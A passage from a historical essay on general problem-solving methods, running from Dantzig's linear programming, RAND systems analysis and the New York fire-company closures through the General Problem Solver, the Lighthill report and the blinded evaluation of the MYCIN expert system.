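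His solution was linear programming, which finds the best combination of activities when each uses resources, and yields benefits, in fixed proportions. Suppose a bakery makes bread and cakes. A batch of bread takes 2 hours of oven time and 1 hour of labour and earns $30. A batch of cakes takes 1 hour of oven time and 3 hours of labour and earns $40. The bakery has 10 oven hours and 15 labour hours a day. If it makes x batches of bread and y of cakes, it wants to maximise

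30x + 40y

subject to 2x + y ≤ 10, x + 3y ≤ 15, and neither x nor y below zero.

On a graph, the plans that meet these limits fill a four-sided figure. Earnings change at a steady rate in any direction, so at least one corner is as good as any other point. Dantzig's simplex method moves from corner to corner.

1. Start with no bread and no cakes, which earns nothing.
2. Move along an edge to a better corner. Five batches of cakes earn $200.
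3. Move again. Three batches of bread and four of cakes earn $250.
4. The only other neighbouring corner is five batches of bread, which earns $150, so stop.

Stopping is safe because the figure has no dents, so a corner that beats its neighbours beats everything else too. Multiplying both limits by 10 and adding them gives 30x + 40y ≤ 250, which also proves, without checking any other plan, that none can earn more than $250. Each multiplier is also what one more hour of oven time or labour would be worth, in this case $10.

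Nobody can draw the figure for thousands of activities, but the procedure is the same. In *Linear Programming*, Dantzig gave the example of assigning 70 men to 70 jobs when each man is better at some jobs than others. There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, far too many for any computer to try one at a time. The simplex method finds the best one on a personal computer in a moment.

The method looked like a general solver because nothing in it depends on bread. The activities can also be flights, shipments of coal or the blending of petrol, which was one of the first commercial uses, in 1952. The economist Tjalling Koopmans saw the implications for general economic planning as soon as Dantzig explained the model. Dantzig thought the largest change was that planners could now state a goal. Before 1947 they had worked from rules that senior people laid down. A naval officer asked how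 to win the war might say by building battleships, and an Air Force general would say bombers. To write a linear program, they would have to specify what the battleships or bombers were meant to achieve.

At an early presentation of linear programming by George Dantzig, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected, "But we all know the world is nonlinear." John von Neumann replied for Dantzig that people should use the method only where its assumptions held. Dantzig later conceded that Hotelling was right, but added that linear constraints can approximate most of the relations in practical planning.

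The more serious gap was uncertainty, because the Air Force had to plan over time without knowing what would happen next. In a memoir published in 1991, Dantzig wrote that this original problem "is still outstanding". He had invented linear programming within a year and it had spread through industry, but 44 years later it had not fully solved the problem he designed it for. Dantzig also praised the economist Wassily Leontief for formulating a model of the American economy, collecting the data and convincing policymakers to use the results. These three steps made the model useful, but an algorithm does none of them, and they turned out to be most of the work in public policy.

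### Systems analysis and the budget

RAND, a research organisation set up after the war to advise the Air Force, extended the wartime approach to weapons that did not yet exist. Its analysts called this systems analysis. They compared whole systems, such as a bomber force with its bases, tankers and crews, by what each would cost and achieve. They had to assume how a future war would go, whereas Blackett had worked with records of real convoys.

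Their first large study, led by Edwin Paxson, compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs, and in 1950 it favoured large numbers of cheap propeller-driven aircraft. Air Force officers rejected it, partly because it counted the cost of aircraft but not the lives of crews. In another study, the Air Force had asked where to put its overseas bases, and Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues pointed out that a surprise attack could destroy the bombers there on the ground. In 1954 they recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refuelling. This time the Air Force took much of the advice. The most valuable step in the study was changing the question the Air Force had asked. McCue likewise observes that the wartime analysts found the best problems for themselves.

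Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, brought RAND economists into the Pentagon and introduced the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System. An ordinary budget lists salaries, fuel and equipment for each service. The new one grouped spending by purpose, so that Air Force missiles and Navy submarines meant to deter the same attack appeared together, with their costs projected several years ahead. Analysts could then ask how much one more missile would add. By one of their estimates, raising the number of one-megaton warheads that reached the Soviet Union from 400 to 800 would increase the share of its industry destroyed from 76 to 77 per cent. That is a strong argument against buying the extra 400 to destroy more industry, although analysts could not use it to work out how much destruction is enough to deter a war.

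In August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson extended the system to the rest of the federal government. In *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads*, Johnson (1965) promised that modern management would help bring every American "the full promise of a finer life" at the least possible cost. Agencies had to define their objectives, analyse other ways of reaching them, and plan spending several years ahead. The Public Interest (1966) commented that this sounded "merely sensible" but might also be revolutionary.

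The analysis was sometimes useful for deciding how to save lives on a fixed budget. In 1966 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare compared programmes by their cost for each death averted. It estimated this cost at under $100 for persuading drivers to wear seat belts, about $3,500 for detecting cervical cancer, and over $40,000 for colorectal cancer. But the seat-belt figure assumed that publicity would change drivers' behaviour. In 1974 Leon Robertson and colleagues reported a controlled trial in which television messages had no effect on belt use. The method also gave no way to decide how many deaths averted were worth a year of better schooling.

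Most agencies had few analysts and little time to prepare. After the first year Johnson claimed benefits from the system but complained that too many agencies had been slow to set it up. Edwin Harper, Fred Kramer and Andrew Rouse studied 16 agencies and reported in 1969 that most still planned and budgeted much as they had before. In 1971 the budget office stopped requiring the system's documents. Allen Schick, writing about its demise two years later, thought that it had never become part of officials' budgeting routines. Agencies had produced the analyses alongside the old budget but negotiated over the latter.

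The Pentagon kept its version, with changes. Acquisition Talk's *How McNamara’s top-down structure was flipped, but equally insidious forces prevailed* (2020) describes how the services came to propose their own programmes, which the Secretary's analysts then reviewed. Jones and McCaffery's *Recent PPBES Transformation in the Defense Department* reports that the department renamed the system in 2003, when it was about to allocate almost $380 billion a year. The system may have lasted there because Defence had a large staff of analysts and one secretary with authority over all the services, but its survival doesn't show that the Pentagon bought the right weapons.

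### Fire engines in New York

John Lindsay, the mayor of New York, wanted to use the Pentagon's kind of analysis on city services, and in 1969 the city and RAND set up the New York City-RAND Institute. Its best-known work was for the Fire Department, which faced a steep rise in alarms. A fire service seemed well suited to this kind of analysis because it does the same job many times a day and keeps records.

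The institute's analysts built a computer simulation of alarms and responses, and also a much simpler formula. In a district of area A with n fire companies free to respond, the average distance to the nearest one is roughly proportional to √(A/n). If the companies are scattered at random over a grid of streets, it is about 0.63 × √(A/n).

| District | Free companies | Average distance | Distance after closing one | Increase |
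|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlying, 16 square miles | 4 | 1.25 miles | 1.45 miles | about 1,000 feet |
| Dense, 4 square miles | 16 | 0.31 miles | 0.32 miles | about 50 feet |
| Dense, with 12 companies already at fires | 4 | 0.63 miles | 0.72 miles | about 500 feet |

Closing a company in the dense district adds little travel distance on a quiet night, but ten times as much on a busy one. The formula accounts for this if the analyst counts only available companies, so the result depends on which nights the analyst considers and how accurate the workload figures are.

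The institute also wrote a program to decide which fire companies should cover a neighbourhood while its own were at a large fire. Existing plans assumed one large fire at a time, which was no longer realistic, and the department adopted the new method. In November 1972 the city closed six companies and moved seven others, partly based on the models. The analysts considered this a success and said it saved several million dollars a year with little loss of protection.

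Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who study public health, reached a very different conclusion. In *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998) they argued that the closures fell on poor, crowded neighbourhoods that burned often, and helped destroy much of the South Bronx. It is hard to determine how much of the destruction the closures caused. Fires had been rising well before 1972, landlords were abandoning buildings, and the city made further cuts in the fiscal crisis of the mid-1970s for reasons that had little to do with a formula. But the Wallaces were right about the measure. Distance to the nearest free company is only a stand-in for deaths and lost homes, and a poorer one where a late response can lose a whole row of buildings. The relocation program solved a real problem, but the case for the closures was weaker because it relied more heavily on that stand-in.

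### Models of whole cities

Planners in the 1960s also tried to simulate entire cities. With federal money, San Francisco and Pittsburgh commissioned computer models meant to let officials test housing or land-use policies before adopting them, as Chile later tried to do for its economy with the CHECO simulator. The contractors built the models, but Garry Brewer of RAND examined both projects in *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and the Consultant* (1973) and found that neither had given the city a tool it could use to make policy.

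The same year Douglass Lee, a planner, published "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", which concluded that such models had achieved none of their goals and probably never would. Lee complained that the models were meant to do too much at once, needed enormous amounts of data, and still gave results too coarse for the decisions officials faced. Adding detail makes a model look more realistic but leaves less data for each part of it. For example, a model that divides a city into 100 districts and sorts households into ten types and homes into another ten has 10,000 categories to fill, and a survey of 20,000 households supplies an average of two for each.

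Lee advised beginning with a particular policy question and building the simplest model that would help, which is close to Vapnik's rule against solving a more general problem on the way to a specific one. Lee's requiem was too gloomy as a forecast. Data and computing became far cheaper, and regional transport agencies now use large models routinely, but their accuracy is still modest. In 2005 Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared forecasts with actual traffic on 210 transport projects and found that half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20 per cent.

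### Wicked problems, the ghetto and the mess

Other critics argued that better models would not be enough, because public problems differ in kind from the ones operations research had solved. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, argued this in "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973). A chess player knows what counts as checkmate, but people who want to reduce poverty disagree about what the problem is. If it is a shortage of jobs, the solution is investment; if it is a lack of skills, training; if it is simply low income, money. How they define the problem therefore determines what kind of solution they choose. Rittel and Webber called such problems "wicked". They added that a wicked problem has no stopping point and that every serious attempt to solve it has consequences nobody can undo, so planners cannot learn by trial and error as engineers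 do.

The first point is very hard to answer, and it applies even to convoys. The US Navy calculated that coastal ships in convoy delivered only 69 per cent of the cargo they could have carried alone, because they waited in port and sailed slowly. Ships sailing alone would deliver more in total for the first six or seven months, but their heavier losses would then put them behind. The choice therefore depended on the aim and on how long the war would last. In a navy, though, someone has the authority to settle the aim.

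But people can make progress on a problem without an agreed formulation of it, and Rittel and Webber claimed too much if they meant otherwise. The share of older Americans in poverty fell from about 35 per cent in 1959 to 15 per cent in 1975, largely because Congress raised pensions, which did not require a theory of poverty. Trial and error is also possible for some policies. From 1968, an experiment in New Jersey gave randomly chosen families a guaranteed income and compared them with families who did not get it.

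In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), Richard Nelson, an economist who had worked at RAND, took up the common complaint that the country could land people on the moon but couldn't solve the problems of the ghetto. Nelson thought a lack of political will, the usual explanation, was only part of the reason. The moon programme had one agency in charge and a clear test of success, and engineers already understood most of the physics. In the ghetto, many people had conflicting interests, and nobody knew what would reliably work. More money can speed up a project when people know roughly how to do it, but here much of the knowledge was missing. The moon landing was therefore poor evidence that the country already knew how to solve these problems, though that knowledge might still be obtainable.

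Russell Ackoff, who had co-written one of the first operations research textbooks and served as president of the American society, was still urging colleagues to take on critical social problems in 1970. By 1979 he had given up on them. He wrote in *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979) that American operations research "is dead even though it has yet to be buried" (quoted in INFORMS's *Memories of Russ Ackoff (1919-2009)*, 2009). According to McGee's Musings' *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (2003), Ackoff blamed academics and the professional societies, and accepted a share of the blame himself because he had helped to start both.

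His main argument was that managers face sets of changing problems that affect one another, which he called messes. An analyst gets a separate problem only by taking it out of a mess. Managers "do not solve problems, they manage messes", he wrote in the paper, as quoted by WIST, a collection of quotations. For example, if emergency patients wait too long at a hospital, an analyst can find the best rota for the emergency doctors. But if the wards are full because older patients have no care home to go to, the new rota will barely shorten the queue.

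Ashby's law of requisite variety had allowed for a way around this when the parts of a system are only loosely connected. Ackoff's objection is strongest when the parts are closely connected, and he didn't show that most management problems are like that. His colleagues also knew about the difficulty. *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems*, a practitioner's article of 1980, accepted his point about messes and asked why people kept putting optimising models into systems that would disturb their results. One reason is that the models can still produce useful improvements, such as a better rota.

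Ackoff's alternative was to plan with people rather than for them. Around 1970 he advised residents of Mantua, a poor Black neighbourhood in Philadelphia where gangs fought in the streets. A local group led by Herman Wrice started a newspaper, organised help with schooling and kept the streets cleaner, and the fighting stopped, at least for a time. This is Ackoff's account of his own project in a single neighbourhood, but the progress there came from people who worked on the problem directly, without a general method.

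### The reply, and which problems yielded

Twenty years later Michael Pidd, then president of Britain's Operational Research Society, judged Ackoff's forecast half right in *The futures of OR* (Pidd, 2001). British practitioners had taken up "soft" methods, which help people with different aims to agree on what the problem is before anyone calculates. But Ackoff had expected too little from mathematics, since companies were using large optimisation models to set prices. The field had become less visible because it had spread. Pidd's graduates worked in banking, health, railways and air traffic control, under titles such as business analyst or credit analyst. *Changing the Future of Operations Research* had warned in 1979 that other fields might absorb the discipline in this way.

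Optimisation has since become routine. Airlines use it to assign crews to flights within the rules on rest, and parcel companies use it to plan delivery routes. In much of the United States, grid operators solve an optimisation problem every day to decide which power stations will run. These problems are large, and some are far harder than anything Dantzig could attempt in 1947. They share a measure that the people in charge accept, a task that recurs often enough to reveal mistakes, and someone with the authority to carry out the answer. The convoys had all three, and relocating fire companies mostly did too. Closing fire companies did not, because the people who bore the risk had not accepted the measure.

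This record is a limited test of deferral, because few people proposed to leave poverty or housing alone until the analysts were ready, and Johnson was expanding social programmes in the same years that he ordered the new budgets. The claim that failed was that methods which had worked for convoys, bombers and refineries would also work for social problems. They did not work on problems that nobody could state in an agreed form, and faster algorithms would not have changed that. Some researchers thought a different kind of computer program might. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had told operations researchers that heuristics, or rules of thumb of the kind people use, would extend their field to ill-structured problems.

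## The General Problem Solver, 1957–1973

Simon and Newell made this case at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon, who studied how people in organisations make decisions, gave the speech, and the society's journal published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Existing methods such as linear programming required well-structured problems, which people can state explicitly in numbers and solve with a known and practicable procedure. Most of an executive's decisions are not well structured. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints examples from the speech, including drafting a sick-leave policy, which calls for words rather than numbers, and judging a school system, whose quality has no clear measure.

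Executives handled these ill-structured problems by judgement and intuition, which Simon and Newell believed they had begun to explain. They and the programmer Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic. Its heuristics often shortened the search but could fail. Simon and Newell expected such programs to improve until machines could handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

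That would be a general solver that could then be used on almost every other problem. Like Ashby, Simon and Newell argued only the weak form and did not tell managers to put off drafting policies until the solver arrived, but they did give dates, which Ashby had not.

### Four predictions for 1967

The speech named four things that would happen within ten years.

| Prediction | By November 1967 | By December 2026 |
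|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | No. The best program played like an ordinary amateur | Yes in effect, from 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | No | Yes. A program settled the Robbins conjecture in algebra in 1996, and AI systems have since proved much more important theorems |
| A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | No | Yes for some critics, with no agreed date |
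| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | No | No |

The music prediction is the hardest to assign a date to, because the answer depends on which critics count. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing counterpoint in 1957, and in the 1990s David Cope's program wrote pieces that some listeners took for Bach.

Psychologists adopted the idea that the mind processes information, but most never wrote their theories as programs. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, traced this split to the mid-1960s, when psychologists made memory their central subject and problem solving a minor one.

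Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, objected within months. Simon and Newell's reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958), summarised his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* quotes Bellman's mocking advice to anyone who wants to be honoured as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." The joke has some truth to it, because one working machine refutes the claim that no machine will ever do a task, while someone who predicts that a machine will do it can always ask for more time.

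### How the program worked

The General Problem Solver (GPS) was Newell, Shaw and Simon's attempt to separate the method of solving problems from knowledge of any particular subject. An early account, *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958), is dated 30 December 1958.

GPS treats a problem as a matter of getting from a starting state to a goal state. A state is one arrangement of the objects in the problem, and an operator is an action that turns one state into another. The program compares the present state with the goal and picks the most important difference between them. It then looks in a table for an operator that can reduce that difference. If it can't apply the operator yet, it makes meeting the missing conditions a new goal and repeats the process. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis.

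The Tower of Hanoi puzzle illustrates the method. A small, a medium and a large disc sit on peg A, with the smallest on top. The aim is to move all three to peg C, one at a time, using peg B as a spare and never putting a disc on a smaller one. A state records which peg each disc is on, an operator moves one disc, and a difference is a disc on the wrong peg. Whoever prepares the problem also ranks the differences, with the large disc as the hardest and the small disc as the easiest.

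1. The large disc should be on C, but the other two are on top of it. The new goal is to get the medium and small discs to B.
2. Of those two, the medium disc is the harder. It can move to B only if the small disc is on C.
3. Nothing blocks the small disc. GPS moves it to C, the medium disc to B, and the small disc on top of the medium one.
4. The large disc is free, and GPS moves it to C.
5. The medium disc is now the hardest difference. It can move to C only if the small disc is on A, so GPS moves the small disc to A, the medium disc to C and the small disc to C.

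That takes seven moves, the fewest possible, and GPS never has to guess. This depends largely on the ranking. Suppose the person preparing the puzzle ranks the small disc as hardest. GPS moves it to C at once, and then can't bring the medium disc to C without taking the small one off again. But GPS also rejects any subgoal that is no easier than the goal it serves. Under the reversed ranking, moving the small disc counts as harder than moving the medium one, so GPS abandons a line that would have worked. *General Problem Solver* prints a run of 16 goals on a logic problem, including one that the program rejected under the same rule.

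### What people had to supply

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed what GPS needs before it can start: a description of the solution or a test for it, terms for describing states, operators with the conditions for using them, tests for detecting differences, and the table connecting differences to operators. In practice it also needed the ranking.

By 1969, when George Ernst and Newell published *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*, they had tried the program on eleven kinds of task. These included symbolic integration, proving theorems in logic, parsing sentences, completing letter series, and measuring out water with two jugs. The table shows what people supplied for three of the others.

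| Task | Representation | Operators | Differences, hardest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | The peg each disc is on | Move a disc | Place of the largest disc, then the next largest, and so on |
| A monkey must use a box to reach bananas | Places of monkey and box, and what the monkey is holding | Walk, push the box, climb, grab the bananas | What the monkey is holding, then the box's place, then the monkey's |
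| Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two | How many of each are on each bank, and where the boat is | Take one or two people across, if cannibals then outnumber missionaries on neither bank | People on the wrong bank, then the boat's place |

GPS was general in that one search procedure handled all of these problems. But to rank the monkey's differences, a person must already know most of the solution, namely that the bananas matter most and that the box has to be in place before the monkey climbs it.

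The choice of representation also matters. Saul Amarel used the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to study how a problem's formulation affects a mechanical solver's work. If a program tracks which bank each of the six people and the boat is on, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible arrangements. If it tracks only the boat's position and the number of missionaries and cannibals on one bank, there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32. The second formulation is better because a person has noticed that it makes no difference which missionary crosses. Ernst and Newell (1967), in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, had already examined representation in GPS.

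Sometimes a change of representation removes the need to search. One of the eleven tasks was to cross each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once in a single walk. No such walk exists, as Leonhard Euler showed in 1736, so GPS could only search without finding one. Euler saw that a walker who passes through a piece of land uses its bridges in pairs, one to arrive and one to leave, so only the places where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. All four pieces of land in Königsberg had an odd number. Nothing in GPS would have led it to count bridges this way.

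Simon accepted part of this criticism. He wrote that much effort "is directed at structuring problems", and that people rarely meet well-structured ones in the world. But he and Newell rejected the claim that structuring is the only real work. If it were, they replied, someone given a series of puzzles of the same kind would find only the first one difficult. They were right that search is still work once a problem has a structure, but a person had to supply that structure to GPS for each new kind of task.

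Simon thought that ill-structured problems would require no new kind of process. An architect designing a house starts with no definite test of success and no complete list of materials or shapes. Simon argued that understanding what the architect does would largely close the gap between designing a house and solving a puzzle. He may have been right, but GPS did not demonstrate this, since it did not design houses.

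### How search grows

Practical problems are harder than GPS's puzzles mostly because they have more possibilities to search. With 10 choices at each step, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, sequences of five steps and 10¹⁵ sequences of fifteen steps. Tripling the number of steps therefore multiplies the work of an exhaustive search by ten billion. The table assumes a computer that checks a million sequences a second.

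| Search | Sequences | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, 10 choices at each | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 15 steps, 10 choices at each | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
| 15 steps, with a heuristic that leaves 3 choices at each | 14 million | 14 seconds |
| 15 steps, split into three separate stages of 5 | 300,000 | 0.3 seconds |

A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time. Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), put the number of move choices in chess at about 10¹²⁰ and concluded that better hardware alone would not be enough. The last two rows show the alternatives, heuristics and planning. Both can be very effective, but someone or something has to know which three choices to keep, or which states to aim for after steps five and ten. If the heuristic discards the right move, the program will never find the solution, however long it runs.

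Chess was the best test of this because its rules are exact and the winner is clear. But a program can't follow a typical position to the end of the game. It searches some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a formula called an evaluation function, so it is solving a different problem that approximates chess. Simon pointed this out in 1973, when the best programs were still of modest strength.

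David Levy, an International Master, bet in 1968 that no program would beat him within ten years. John McCarthy, who had coined the term artificial intelligence, staked £250 against him. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy won in 1978 by beating CHESS 4.7, a mainframe program. McCarthy had expected master-level play to depend on recognising patterns and "chess ideas". But the strong programs that appeared by 1975 relied on good engineering and extensive search, which Newell put at about a million positions per move.

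In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It used special-purpose chips to examine about 200 million positions a second, and its engineers had tuned its evaluation function with help from grandmasters. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, objected that it was too early to count Simon and Newell's prediction as met, because a machine tuned to beat Kasparov would probably not have survived the championship's qualifying rounds. The objection was reasonable then, but it mattered little after the program Deep Fritz beat the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006. The 1997 match was not for the title, but Simon and Newell had allowed for rules that would bar computers from the championship.

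So a computer did become the strongest chess player, using heuristic search, as Simon and Newell had expected. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so it had solved one of the downstream problems without being a general solver.

### The Lighthill report and its critics

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which was receiving more and more applications for AI research, asked James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids, spent two months on his survey of the field. The Council published it with several responses as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

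Lighthill approved of research on practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system, but he was much more critical of the work between them, which included robots and general problem solving. He wrote that the performance of general problem-solving programs "on actual problems has always been disappointing". Programs succeeded when, and only when, their authors had put in substantial human knowledge of the subject. He gave the example of DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. Chess programs had reached the standard of an English county club player, and Lighthill thought their intelligence came from the people who had written the evaluation function. He blamed the general failure on the "combinatorial explosion", the growth in possibilities described above, and singled out machine translation as the most notorious disappointment.

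Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, answered that the research Lighthill disliked had its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and that automation and brain modelling could hardly flourish without it. McCarthy made a similar complaint in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence*" and added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Heuristics were usually defined as devices for reducing it. Minsky's figures from 1961 show that McCarthy was right about the history. But knowing about the explosion did not mean that researchers could overcome it, and McCarthy conceded much of this. The inventors of GPS had believed that any problem-solving ability would fit their scheme, and had published predictions based on that belief. "Regrettably they were mistaken," McCarthy wrote. He expected that somebody would eventually find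 a general scheme that worked, but asked inventors to be more guarded in the meantime.

McCarthy also disputed one of Lighthill's favourite comparisons. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for airliners, which used ordinary control engineering and performed better than pilots. McCarthy replied that it worked because the runway was straight and clear and radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position. A machine landing on an unprepared dirt strip would have to find the strip, tell it from a road, and look out for cows. McCarthy had identified a problem that the specialised method leaves unsolved, which is a fair defence of AI research. His reply also supports Lighthill's main finding, since the landing system relied on having most of its problem structured in advance.

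The report led to a severe loss of confidence in AI among British academics and their funders, which lasted until the early 1980s. Lighthill's own forecasts had a mixed record. He reported a general view that broad systems able to learn and use a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and none existed by 2000. But he wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and by the 1990s banks were using programs to read handwritten amounts on cheques.

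He also underestimated how useful heuristic search would become. In 1968 researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a search method that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. Versions of it now find routes on maps and in computer games. The institute's STRIPS program adapted means-ends analysis to plan a robot's actions, and planners descended from it have scheduled work in logistics and space missions. Newell observed in 1983 that search kept appearing even in the newer programs built around stored knowledge. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), he spent the rest of his career trying to overcome the limits of GPS and its relatives. His last large program, Soar, was another attempt at a general theory of the mind.

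### Late or false

None of the four 1957 predictions had come true by their deadline, but three have since. In 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where the chess prediction had appeared. In his reply, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

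He had a point against people who thought no machine could ever do such things. But for someone deciding whether to wait, a forecast is wrong if its date is wrong. A firm that in 1957 put off a problem until computers could play championship chess would have expected to wait ten years and would have waited forty. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports that Simon himself put the error at a factor of four. Planners could not have corrected for this by multiplying every forecast by four, because the predictions were not all late by the same factor. The theorem took 39 years if the Robbins conjecture was important enough to count, and longer if it was not, and the prediction about psychology has still not come true after 69 years.

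When a prediction comes true late, it also matters whether it does so for the reason given. Simon and Newell's reason for expecting a computer chess champion was largely correct, so they deserve more credit than someone who merely guessed that there would be one someday. Their reason for expecting machines to handle ill-structured problems has proved less accurate. GPS never handled such problems, and the programs that eventually did were not descended from it.

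Open Philanthropy (2016), in a review of old AI forecasts, noted that the speech's largest claim had no deadline. The claim was that computers would handle a range of problems "coextensive" with that of the human mind. In 2020 Conversable Economist judged that computers were still far from this. By December 2026 they were much closer, and a general AI model could draft a sick-leave policy from a one-line request.

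Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, judges today's models by the 1958 standard and argues that people still do most of the work for them. The paper lists seventeen human contributions, from training data to the wording of the prompt, and only one by the machine, adjusting its own parameters. Most of those human contributions, however, go into building a model once, whereas GPS needed fresh preparation for every kind of task. Roitblat also argued that such models could not solve problems that require a new insight and have no known answer, but AI systems have since solved some in mathematics. The criticism still applies where nobody can say what a good answer would be. For example, a firm that has a model write its sick-leave policy still has to decide how to weigh the policy's costs against the welfare of its staff.

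## Expert systems, the Fifth Generation project and Cyc, 1965 to the 2020s

In 1965, while the builders of the General Problem Solver were adapting it to new puzzles, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg took nearly the opposite approach at Stanford University. They began work on DENDRAL, the program for analysing molecules that Lighthill later used as an example. Its data came from an instrument that breaks a substance into fragments and weighs them. The program listed the structures that could have produced those fragments and used chemists' rules about which bonds break easily to shorten the list. Feigenbaum found that adding chemical knowledge improved the results far more than refining the search did.

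He concluded that a program's power comes mainly from what it knows. In a 1991 paper, he and Douglas Lenat, a former Stanford colleague, stated as a principle that a system performs well "primarily because of the knowledge that it can bring to bear".

This changed what a general solver would look like. Newell and Simon had hoped that programs in every field could rely mainly on one search method. The new programs, called expert systems, had a general inference engine, which only drew conclusions from rules, and a separate knowledge base, which held the rules. Builders could write the engine once and supply it with rules for medicine, geology or tax, one field at a time.

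### How MYCIN reasoned

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Treatment often has to start before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work with incomplete evidence. One of its several hundred rules, put into plain English, was:

*If the organism does not keep the purple dye of the Gram stain, and is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, then there is evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides.*

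The engine worked backwards from the question.

1. It took identifying the organism as its goal, and found every rule that could help.
2. It tried one of those rules and checked its conditions.
3. If it had no value for a condition, it looked for other rules that could supply one. Failing that, it asked the doctor.
4. It combined the evidence from all the rules that applied, and then chose drugs to cover the likely organisms.

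The doctor typed the answers one at a time, as *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows for a session in June 1978.

The 0.6 in the rule is a certainty factor, an expert's estimate of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. Suppose a second rule, about where the infection began, supports the same organism with a factor of 0.5. The first rule leaves 0.4 of doubt and the second removes half of it, so the combined factor is

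0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

The order of the rules does not affect the combined factor. If the doctor is only 0.8 sure that the organism is rod-shaped, the engine first multiplies 0.6 by 0.8, which gives 0.48, and the combined factor falls to 0.74.

The arithmetic treats each rule as separate evidence. Ten rules with a certainty factor of 0.3 each combine to 0.97, which may be reasonable if they depend on unrelated findings but is badly wrong if they all reflect the same fever. In 1986 David Heckerman showed that certainty factors agree with probability theory only under strong assumptions of independence. But when William Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded off MYCIN's certainty factors, most of the recommended treatments stayed the same, partly because one drug often works against several organisms.

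Nothing in MYCIN's engine referred to bacteria. In a grant application, Cohen and Buchanan proposed to build on MYCIN to help experts in other fields put their knowledge into programs. William van Melle, another member of the group, then took out the medical rules and called what was left EMYCIN, for "empty MYCIN". With new rules, the same engine could interpret tests of lung function. So the general capability now existed, at least for problems that people could express as a few hundred rules.

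### A blinded test, and no patients

The best evidence about MYCIN comes from *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from hospital records. The prescriptions for each case came from the program, five Stanford specialists, three less senior people and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer, whereas the judges in an earlier study had known which advice came from the program.

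| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow in infectious diseases | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Hospital resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
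| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but only two ratings above the best specialist. The significance test compared all ten prescribers at once, so the student's low score contributed to the result. With ten cases, the safe conclusion is that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, which was still remarkable. It also prescribed fewer drugs than the treating doctors, who gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, although six of those eight patients needed one or none.

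The judges also disagreed with each other. In one case four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four would have added a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. The choice of an antibiotic was therefore not quite checkable. Yu and colleagues also needed eight busy specialists to rate ten cases, which is too much work for everyday use.

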